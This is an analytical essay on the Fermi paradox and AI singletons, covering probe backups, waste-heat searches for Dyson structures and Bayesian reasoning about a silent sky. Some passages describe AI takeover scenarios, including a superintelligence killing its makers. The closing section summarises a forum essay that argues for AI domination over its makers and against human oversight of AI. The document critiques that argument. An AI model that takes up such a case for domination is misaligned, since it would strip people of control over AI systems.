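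Expansion waves that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and begin to appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have overtaken half the universe by today if roughly one galaxy in a million had ever started one. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. The no-exploration claim can therefore have very few exceptions, though this applies only to aggressive, unstoppable expansion. A civilisation that sent out a few scouts or archives would not count.

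### Whether a backup is worth the risk

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, has the more modest kind of launch in mind. In his June 2026 preprint he argues that the quiet backups he expects from a rational AI become worthwhile once a civilisation's machines can run industry in space without much help. His example is a 10 kg probe that travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

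½*mv*² = ½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ J

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. He compares this with a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collector in space near the Earth. That is a little generous, since a perfect collector would take about nine hours and one that was 30 per cent efficient more than a day. But the energy is small by any standard. A probe for each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years would need about as much as humanity uses in six hours, before adding losses at launch and some means of stopping. At the same speed, a probe could cross the Galactic disk in about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

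Ivliev allows for imperfect replicators and estimates that if each successful probe makes two or three more, there will be between a million and a billion within a few million years. He describes this growth as bounded and says the civilisation would keep the authority to shut down any of its probes. But an order could take thousands of years to arrive, so each probe would have to enforce the limit on itself.

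He sums up the case for backups in a condition:

*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation without backups elsewhere. *V* is the long-term value the civilisation places on its survival, knowledge and biological heritage, and *c* is the fraction of its energy budget that the programme would use. Because *c* is so small, Ivliev thinks almost any risk of catastrophe justifies some backups.

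The condition doesn't work as written, because the left side is an amount of value per billion years and the right side is a share of an energy budget. Measuring value in units a thousand times smaller would make *V* a thousand times larger, which could change the condition from false to true without changing the decision itself. The condition also assumes that a backup would save everything the civilisation values, but a probe might fail on the way or survive only as an archive that nobody reads. Finally, it has no term for the danger that the probes become rivals, although Ivliev discusses that danger elsewhere in the preprint and recommends strict limits on copying.

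A version with these terms added would be

*p* × *s* × *b* × *V* > *C* + *r* × *D*

where all the probabilities cover the same period and all the values use the same unit:

- *p* is the probability that the civilisation loses its home.
- *s* is the probability that a backup then survives and works.
- *b* is the share of *V* that the backup would preserve.
- *C* is the value of whatever else the civilisation could have done with the resources.
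- *r* is the probability that the programme produces a dangerous rival.
- *D* is what the civilisation would lose to that rival.

Suppose *V* is 1, *p* is 10 per cent, *s* is 50 per cent and *b* is 40 per cent, so the left side is 0.02. Suppose also that *C* is a billionth and that a rival would take everything, so *D* is 1. The civilisation should then launch if *r*, the risk of a rival, is below about 2 per cent, and stay at home if it is above. Ivliev is right that launching takes little energy, but the energy hardly affects the answer once the other terms are included. The decision depends on *r*, which nobody knows how to estimate.

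Whether a singleton should launch a backup also depends on its goal. Counter has little to fear from a rebellious branch, so *D* is small and it should usually launch. A singleton that values only its own supremacy gets nothing from a copy that outlives it, so *b* is zero and no risk at home would make a backup worthwhile. A civilisation might also care a great deal about the future but reject backups because it fears its own probes more than supernovas. Ivliev therefore goes too far in saying that a civilisation could reject all backups in favour of computing at home only if it faced no risk of catastrophe or put no value on the long term.

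Still, *r* is close to zero for probes as limited as the scouts a cautious singleton might send. A civilisation that wants only to preserve its knowledge could even send engraved metal plates to a thousand stars. Ivliev's argument also requires only a few civilisations to decide to launch, and some probably would if goals vary as much as the orthogonality thesis allows.

### When an AI destroys its makers

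Perhaps few civilisations get as far as this choice. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024), an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI usually ends them first. A great filter, Hanson's term, is a barrier that stops nearly all life from developing into a civilisation others could see. Garrett argues that AI develops much faster than spaceflight, so the danger arrives while everyone still lives on one planet. Rival powers might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident. Later, a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a lethal virus.

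He estimates that civilisations would then be detectable for only 100 to 200 years. In the Drake equation, he sets the astronomical factors at about 0.1 per year and takes an optimistic combined value of 0.1 for the chances that life, intelligence and technology follow. The number of civilisations that are detectable at any one time is therefore

*N* = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*

where *L* is how many years each one lasts. With *L* between 100 and 200, there would be one or two in the whole Galaxy, and radio astronomers could easily have missed them.

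That may explain why the makers are silent, but a superintelligence that killed them would still be there. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that such a civilisation's activities should then show up in searches for technosignatures. Garrett takes the lack of technosignatures as further support for a filter, and he suggests in his conclusion that the machines may perish with their makers.

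A nuclear war could destroy an AI's data centres along with its makers' cities, and an AI that depended on people to run its power stations would fail soon after they died. These cases are most plausible for systems short of superintelligence. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need living beings to support it. If a superintelligence killed its makers and then stayed at home for reasons like Hand's, those reasons would explain the silence whether or not it had killed them.

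The filter would also have to work almost every time. Garrett's figures imply one new technological civilisation per century. At that rate, the Galaxy would have produced 50 million of them over five billion years. If even one in a million had left behind a machine that spread, there would have been 50 such machines, and any one of them could have crossed the Galaxy long ago. Armstrong and Sandberg add that civilisations might launch their first probes only a few decades after acquiring dangerous technology, and that some might settle their whole planetary system before they take the greatest risks. Civilisations could be much rarer than Garrett's optimistic values suggest, and he notes that biologists often think they are, but then AI would not be needed to explain an empty Galaxy.

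### The heat of a machine that stays home

A machine that outlived its makers and never travelled could still be detected by its heat. Suppose it surrounded the Sun with a black shell at the Earth's distance and absorbed all the sunlight. Once its temperature settled, the shell would have to lose energy as fast as it absorbed it. Any energy used for computing would also end up as heat. All of this heat would have to leave from the outer surface, because the inner surface faces only the Sun and other parts of the shell.

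A black surface at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts from each square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If the Sun's output is *L* and the shell's radius is *r*, then

*L* = 4π*r*² × σ*T*⁴, so *T* = [*L* / (4π*r*²σ)]^(1/4)

The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. A shell around it at the Earth's distance, 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, would have an area of about 2.81 × 10²³ square metres, so each square metre would have to radiate about 1,360 watts. This gives a temperature of 394 K, or 121 °C.

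Wien's law gives the wavelength, in micrometres, at which such a surface glows most strongly as 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvins, or about 7.4 micrometres here. The Sun peaks near 0.5 micrometres, in visible light. The star would no longer be visible to the eye, but an infrared telescope would detect an object giving off as much energy as before.

The machine could make its outer surface colder by making the shell bigger. The temperature falls as the inverse square root of the radius, while the area grows as the square of the radius.

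| Radius (Earth's distance = 1) | Temperature | Peak wavelength | Area compared with first shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 K | 7.4 micrometres | 1 |
| 10 | 125 K | 23 micrometres | 100 |
| 100 | 39 K | 74 micrometres | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 K | 233 micrometres | 1,000,000 |

All four shells give off the same 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, but the colder ones radiate it at longer wavelengths. At 39 K the glow is in the far infrared, where cold interstellar dust also shines, so it would be easier to overlook or mistake for something natural. A radiator colder than the 2.7 K background can't shed heat into space.

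Larger shells soon require impractical amounts of material. An iron shell a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh almost four times as much as the Earth at a radius of 100 astronomical units, and more than Jupiter at 1,000. But a machine might use cold radiators even if it weren't trying to hide, because by Landauer's principle the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 39 K is about a tenth of that at 394 K.

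Using less power is a more effective way to hide. If the machine collected 1 per cent of the sunlight with scattered panels at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the panels would still be warm, at about 331 K. This is a little cooler than the full shell, because with so few panels their sunward faces would also lose heat to space. Their glow would have about a hundredth of the full shell's power and would peak near 9 micrometres, while the other 99 per cent of the Sun's light would shine past the panels.

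A machine that ran on 10¹⁷ watts would use 5,000 times as much power as humanity does today, but would add less than a billionth to the energy coming from its star. The Earth gives off about 10¹⁷ watts of heat from the sunlight it absorbs, so from another planetary system the machine would be about as hard to detect as a small warm planet.

A machine's visibility therefore depends more on how much energy its goal requires than on whether it travels. Hand's loner would be conspicuous if it used the whole output of its star, while Keeper might need only enough power to guard its land. Expansion can also be hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg think we would probably not notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. They also think probes that reached the Milky Way could discreetly go on to every star, using power from small collectors in perhaps a dozen systems. Infrared surveys look for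 civilisations that use vast amounts of energy. To find less conspicuous ones, Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in our planetary system for small, inactive objects.

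## What the silent sky does and does not show

Astronomers have looked for probes, settlement, signals and waste heat, but much more thoroughly for some than for others. Waste heat is best suited to a large search, because a telescope that maps the whole sky in the infrared records millions of stars and galaxies whether or not anyone there wants to communicate. Astronomers can therefore look for a machine that stays at home and sends no signals, as well as for one that spreads.

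### Heat from whole galaxies

NASA's WISE satellite mapped the sky in 2010 at four infrared wavelengths between 3.4 and 22 micrometres. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used its data to check about 100,000 galaxies for a Type III civilisation, which uses most of the starlight in its galaxy. On the same scale, which the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a Type II civilisation uses the energy output of one star. Hart's argument motivated the search. If it holds in other galaxies, most of them should be either unsettled or fully settled, and the fully settled ones might glow in the infrared.

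Griffith and colleagues describe a civilisation's energy with four quantities, each a fraction of the starlight available to it. The civilisation absorbs α, obtains ε from other sources, gives off γ as waste heat and disposes of ν in other forms, such as radio signals. Energy has to balance, so

α + ε = γ + ν

A galaxy with γ close to 1 would shine mostly in the mid-infrared. No galaxy in the sample converted more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared light, and only 50 were bright enough at those wavelengths that they could have converted more than 50 per cent.

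Those 50 are not good candidates, because ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat. One of them is Arp 220, a well-known pair of merging galaxies. Dust is also why the limit is so loose. If a civilisation used a tenth of the starlight in a dusty spiral galaxy, its waste heat would be very hard to distinguish from the dust's. Use of a few per cent would be noticeable in a dust-free elliptical galaxy, but the filter Griffith and colleagues used to remove stars from their sample also removed many ellipticals.

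A search that finds nothing can still limit how common something is. If none of *N* galaxies shows a feature that the search would have caught, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 3/*N* of all such galaxies have it. This is because, if the true share were 3/*N*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 3/*N*)^*N*, or about 5 per cent. If a search of 100,000 galaxies finds none that turns more than 85 per cent of its starlight into heat, the rule implies that fewer than about one in 33,000 does so. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies this rule to a sample of nearby galaxies.

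A civilisation might escape a mid-infrared search by using enormous, very cold radiators. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) describes the astronomer Brian Lacki's search for such civilisations. He found none among roughly three million galaxies and concluded that Type III societies effectively do not exist in the observable universe. But his limits apply only to galaxies that are completely enclosed and very cold.

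These surveys test for waste heat, and for settlement only in its most extreme form. They are strong evidence against the idea that civilisations commonly rebuild whole galaxies, but almost no evidence against a civilisation that has enclosed a thousand stars, a hundred-millionth of the stars in a galaxy like ours.

### Heat from nearby stars

To find a machine that never left its home system, astronomers have to examine stars one at a time. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, examined about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and in 2024 reported seven that gave off more infrared light than expected. Between 7 and 17 per cent of each star's apparent output was in the infrared, as collectors at 100 to 300 K would produce if they surrounded part of the star. All seven are M-dwarfs, the kind of star that Hand thought a long-lived machine would choose. The researchers later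 added three more stars to the list.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the candidates, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope. The images show a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, too close for WISE to separate, since it blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22. At 15 micrometres, only about 2 per cent of the light comes from star D, and the rest comes from the galaxy behind it. Collectors warm enough to explain the signal would have to be no farther from their star than roughly the Earth is from the Sun. Seen from Earth, they would span less than a hundredth of an arcsecond, so the star and collectors would have appeared as a single point in the Webb images.

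In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) had meanwhile compared old images of nine candidates to see whether the infrared light came from the star's exact position. The tenth candidate, G, already had an explanation.

| Candidates | What astronomers have found |
|---|---|
| D, E | Background galaxies that produce the excess infrared light |
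| G | An active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| A | A radio source at the star's position, probably a galaxy |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence of contamination |
| I | No obvious sign of contamination |

It is not very reassuring that Ren and colleagues found no obvious problem with candidate I, because they found none with D either. Their method compares positions, so it can miss a galaxy almost directly behind the star.

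The project had expected only two or three such coincidences. It estimated that about one star in 80,000 had a suitable galaxy close enough to confuse WISE, and that some 200,000 of the five million stars were bright enough for WISE to detect at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those 200,000 stars may have been too faint to detect by themselves, and were counted only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. That figure is too high, since other checks would have caught many of them, but Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that faint, dusty galaxies explain every candidate.

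The search tests for Hand's loner, but only for one that uses a large share of its star's light. The search covered about one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars.

### Signals and nearby objects

The limits on signals are strong only for extremely powerful transmitters. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) calculates that at most one in 2,000 large galaxies contains a 250-gigahertz radio beacon as powerful as all of a galaxy's starlight, and the limit is stricter at some other frequencies. The limits disappear for much weaker beacons, because most galaxies naturally produce that much radio noise.

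*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites estimates that someone with our technology could detect humanity's ordinary transmissions from about 59 light-years away. For a powerful message aimed at the listener, the estimates run from about 100 to 4,800 light-years. The Galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so most of it could be full of civilisations as noisy as ours without our knowing.

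Searching our own planetary system is the only direct test for probes, and people have searched very little of it. A probe one metre wide reflects a millionth as much sunlight as an equally reflective asteroid one kilometre wide in the same place, because the light reflected is proportional to area. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids, but their catalogues of the main belt between Mars and Jupiter are very incomplete even for objects much larger than a probe. Spacecraft have photographed most of the Moon in enough detail to show a car, but the photographs would not show anything buried under the dust.

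Ivliev, who expects expansion to be quiet, treats the absence of artefacts near us as evidence that no old civilisation ever sent probes this way. This evidence is weak so far. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a probe is here, and that searches to date had a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that a probe is here only to 49.7 per cent.

### One exception is enough

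These searches do not rule out civilisations that restrain themselves. But as Hart pointed out, restraint explains why none has reached us only if every civilisation that could have done so held back. Bostrom likewise argued in *Where Are They?* (2008) that a single exception would be enough.

A singleton helps explain the silent sky. Suppose a civilisation contains 1,000 groups that could each launch a self-replicating probe, and each group independently has a 99 per cent chance of never doing so. The chance that none of them launches is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If a singleton decides for everyone, with the same 99 per cent chance of never launching, the chance that no probe is launched rises to 0.99.

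The problem then returns among civilisations. If 1,000 singletons decide independently, each with the same 99 per cent chance of staying quiet, the chance that they all do is again 0.00004. Only a link between their decisions can change this. If they all share one outcome, perhaps because each discovers the same decisive reason, the chance of silence is 0.99. Let *c* be the probability that such a link exists. Then

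P(silence) = 0.99*c* + 0.00004 × (1 − *c*)

Even if *c* is only 0.1, the linked case accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the total. Anyone who explains the silence by restraint among many civilisations therefore relies on convergence, whether or not they say so.

The convergence also has to be extremely reliable. If each civilisation has a one in a thousand chance of breaking away, the chance that 1,000 of them all stay quiet is only 37 per cent. Garrett's figures imply about 50 million civilisations over the Galaxy's history. For silence to be more likely than not, each would need less than a one in 70 million chance of breaking away. A law of physics could be that reliable, but it is much harder to believe that a preference for contemplation would be, or a moral argument that each machine has to find persuasive.

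The alternative to convergence is outside enforcement, which would not require other civilisations to agree. One old civilisation could forbid expansion across a whole region, as in the aestivation hypothesis, or send out the police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. But the enforcer must already be nearby when a new civilisation tries to launch, since even a radio message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. It must therefore have expanded, contrary to the no-exploration claim, and stayed hidden. If it could control everyone in the Galaxy, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's strict sense, on a far larger scale than singletons that do not expand.

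### What silence does to the odds

We can use the same numbers to work out which beliefs the silence should change. Silence here means that no civilisation has visibly spread through our part of space. Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone gives a probability of 0.4 to no other civilisations within range, 0.3 to many that decide independently, and 0.3 to many that converge. They think convergence is as likely to lead to expansion as to quiet and, for simplicity, treat civilisations that converge on quiet as certain to be quiet. Each updated probability is the original multiplied by the chance of silence in that case, then divided by the total of these products, which is 0.55.

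| Possibility | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No others | 0.40 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Many, independent | 0.30 | 0.00004 | 0.00 |
| Many, converging on quiet | 0.15 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Many, converging on expansion | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Convergence and independence started out equally likely, and convergence is now about 12,000 times more likely. Yet the probability of convergence as a whole has fallen from 0.30 to 0.27, because the silence has ruled out half of it. The probability that nobody is there has risen the most.

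The starting numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends on how likely convergence is to produce quiet. With these priors, silence raises the overall probability of convergence only if that likelihood is above 57 per cent. Someone who thinks expansion helps with almost any goal would put it much lower. At 10 per cent, silence lowers the overall probability of convergence from 0.30 to 0.07.

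The odds of "no others" against "converging on quiet" are 8 to 3 both before and after we observe a silent sky, because both possibilities predict one. Another thousand years of the same silence would therefore not help us choose between them. That choice depends on the priors, and so on how often life and intelligence arise.

### Whether anyone else is there

Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord think that the puzzle comes mostly from treating guesses about life as if they were facts. They illustrate this with nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, that multiply together to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor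 at random from its whole range, 21 per cent of the galaxies came out empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the Drake equation, using ranges meant to reflect current science. By far the widest range was for how often life begins on a suitable planet. They centred it on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This gives about a 42 per cent chance that life begins on fewer than one suitable planet in ten billion. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They then calculated how much different kinds of silence should raise the probability that we are alone.

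| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No Type III civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The row for Type III civilisations is based on a 50 per cent chance that they are possible and, if they are, a 1 per cent chance that any given civilisation becomes one. Listening to nearby stars barely changes the answer, while the absence of settlers almost determines it. But that last row depends on the assumption that some civilisations would have settled the Galaxy if they existed, which is false if the no-exploration claim is true.

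Sandberg and colleagues deal with this by separating two ways of failing to notice someone. If *K* observations each have an independent chance *p* of missing a civilisation, and *L* is the chance that an observation which works properly finds nothing, the chance of finding nothing at all is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*]^*K*

If there is instead a chance *p* that something hides every civilisation at once, the chance of finding nothing is

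*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*^*K*

With *p* at 0.99, *K* at 1,000 and *L* at zero, these formulas give 0.00004 and 0.99, the same values as in the earlier example. Universal restraint is a systematic failure, so more observations cannot overcome it.

The possibility that all civilisations are invisible need not be very likely to make a difference. If silence is certain when we are alone, a 10 per cent chance that they are all invisible lowers the final probability that we are alone from 99.6 per cent to about 91. A 50 per cent chance lowers it to about 68, so we would still probably be alone, but not almost certainly. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusions hold unless one starts out thinking that systematic failure is very likely, which seems right.

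A more basic doubt is whether the range for the origin of life should be so wide. A biologist who thought that life starts readily on warm, wet planets would reject a spread of 50 powers of ten, and much of the puzzle would return. The result survives some other changes. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was still 41 per cent. It was 30 per cent when they recombined other researchers' published estimates instead of using their own ranges.

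### Why life on Mars could be bad news

Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless. He was reasoning from Hanson's idea of the great filter, a barrier that makes it hard for visible civilisations to arise. If the barrier is behind us, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, humanity has already been lucky enough to pass it. Life that arose independently on Mars would show that life starts fairly easily, which would make a barrier still ahead of us more likely. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria, because they would show that more of the early steps are fairly easy.

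Bostrom looked for steps in evolution that happened only once and took a very long time. Simple cells, for instance, took about 1.8 billion years to give rise to cells with a nucleus, and as far as anyone knows this happened only once. Sight and flight evolved several times, so they were probably not the barrier to intelligent life.

A barrier ahead of us must also allow almost no exceptions. Asteroid impacts would not qualify, because some civilisations would get lucky and survive them. Bostrom thought the best candidate was a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. Sandberg and colleagues consider a barrier in the past more likely, and their calculations suggest that the silence is weak evidence that we are doomed. Accounting for the silence lowers their median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but reduces the median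 lifetime of a civilisation by no more than about half.

Finding life on Mars would change that calculation, and it would also matter for convergence. Suppose it lowered the earlier probability of "no others" from 0.4 to 0.1 and raised the rest in proportion. Given the same silence, the probability of quiet convergence would then be 0.69, and that of being alone 0.31. The table leaves out universal self-destruction, which would take some of the 0.69. Bostrom's filter is anything that prevents a visible civilisation, so a policy of staying quiet would count as part of it. Even if life turned out to be common, then, a filter ahead of us need not mean extinction. Bostrom set aside a universal policy of quiet as unlikely because of the exception problem.

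### Civilisations that have not reached us yet

The sky could also look empty because the expanding civilisations are too far away for us to have seen yet. Hanson and three colleagues modelled this in 2021, and Moore (2022) explains their model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a review with the same title as their paper. "Loud" civilisations expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet ones lack at least one of these traits.

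One of the model's three parameters is *n*, the number of very unlikely steps between a lifeless planet and a technological civilisation. The chance that a planet has completed them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. With six steps, a common estimate, a planet is 64 times as likely to have finished by the end of its habitable period as by the halfway point. Most civilisations should therefore appear late, many of them around small stars whose planets may stay habitable for trillions of years, which makes humanity surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that loud civilisations will fill the universe before long and prevent new ones from arising, so a civilisation like ours can appear only early on.

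The other parameters are the chance that a quiet civilisation turns loud and the speed at which loud ones expand. Speed explains why we would not see them. If a civilisation starts at a distance *D* and its frontier moves at speed *v*, the time between its first light reaching us and its arrival is

*D*/*v* − *D*/*c*

where *c* is the speed of light. For a start one billion light-years away, this is a billion years at half the speed of light but only about ten million at 99 per cent. Few observers would happen to live during so short a warning. In a typical run of the model, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we would meet one in about 200 million years.

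A single expanding civilisation would undermine restraint as an explanation for the silence only if it began expanding early enough and near enough for us to see it or for it to have reached us. The silence is therefore good evidence about our Galaxy and its neighbours, but poor evidence about civilisations a few billion light-years away.

The results are much less favourable to quiet neighbours. If a quiet civilisation lasts a million years, the chance of one turning loud must be below one in 10,000 for even one other to have ever existed in our Galaxy, and below one in ten million for one to be active here now. Almost every quiet civilisation would have to stay quiet, which again requires convergence.

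Critics dispute the inference from our early date to the model. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place among all the humans who will ever live that humanity will probably end soon. The inference requires us to imagine knowing the whole history of the universe but not our own place in it, and it is hard to say how plausible loud civilisations should seem from that position. Similar reasoning can also count against the model. If loud civilisations fill the universe, most intelligent beings will belong to one and live much later than we do, so we would be unlikely to find ourselves early and outside any of them.

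The scenario also depends on five assumptions. Loud civilisations must be fast, lasting, visible and hostile to newcomers, and must arise at the rate that the unlikely steps predict. If each assumption had an even chance of holding, given those before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 3 per cent.

Critics especially doubt that fast expansion must be visible. Probes might get their fuel from planets without enclosing any stars. A civilisation that expected to meet others might avoid large changes, because these could make it look aggressive, attract attackers or ruin territory it might have shared. Moore makes the related point that the model depends on our being able to see the edge of an occupied region. If we cannot, many more arrangements fit what we observe. One reader of his review suspected that the model is based on human habits that aliens may not share. Another replied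 that the model requires only some civilisations to expand, since those will fill the universe.

### From silence to a dominating AI

A forum essay, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, argues from the silence that either humanity is first or something stops civilisations like ours from changing the cosmos on a large scale. According to the essay, industry on that scale requires enormous computing power, and anyone with that much will build AGI before they settle the stars, because AGI brings benefits sooner. Humans are unlikely to limit themselves voluntarily for long, so the essay concludes that the barrier is probably an AI powerful enough to impose a limit on its whole civilisation.

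Such an AI could wipe out its makers, persuade them or coerce them. The essay considers coercion the most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and an AI that killed its makers would still need its own reason to stay small. The essay concludes that researchers should be sceptical of plans for AI that leave people broadly in charge, and might do better to make AI domination humane.

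One reader objected that we see no traces of large AI civilisations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. Someone replied that without domination we would have to explain restraint twice, once for the makers and once for their machines. That is a fair point about what happens inside one civilisation, and any singleton has the same advantage.

A dominating AI in each civilisation would not by itself explain why none of them expands. If 1,000 civilisations each come under a dominating AI, and each AI independently has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the probability that none expands is still only about 0.00004. According to the essay, coercion follows if AIs converge on treating open-ended expansion as dangerous or wrong, but that convergence is what most needs an argument. A dominating AI like Counter, whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible,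 would use its power to expand faster.

The essay also dismisses too quickly the possibility that we are alone. It grants that humanity could be first but calls this a narrow possibility, whereas Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52 per cent before they count any of the silence as evidence. If we are alone, the sky would be silent whether AIs usually dominate their makers, serve them or never get built, so the silence is no evidence about how AIs behave. On the illustrative numbers above, the chance that we are alone is 73 per cent.
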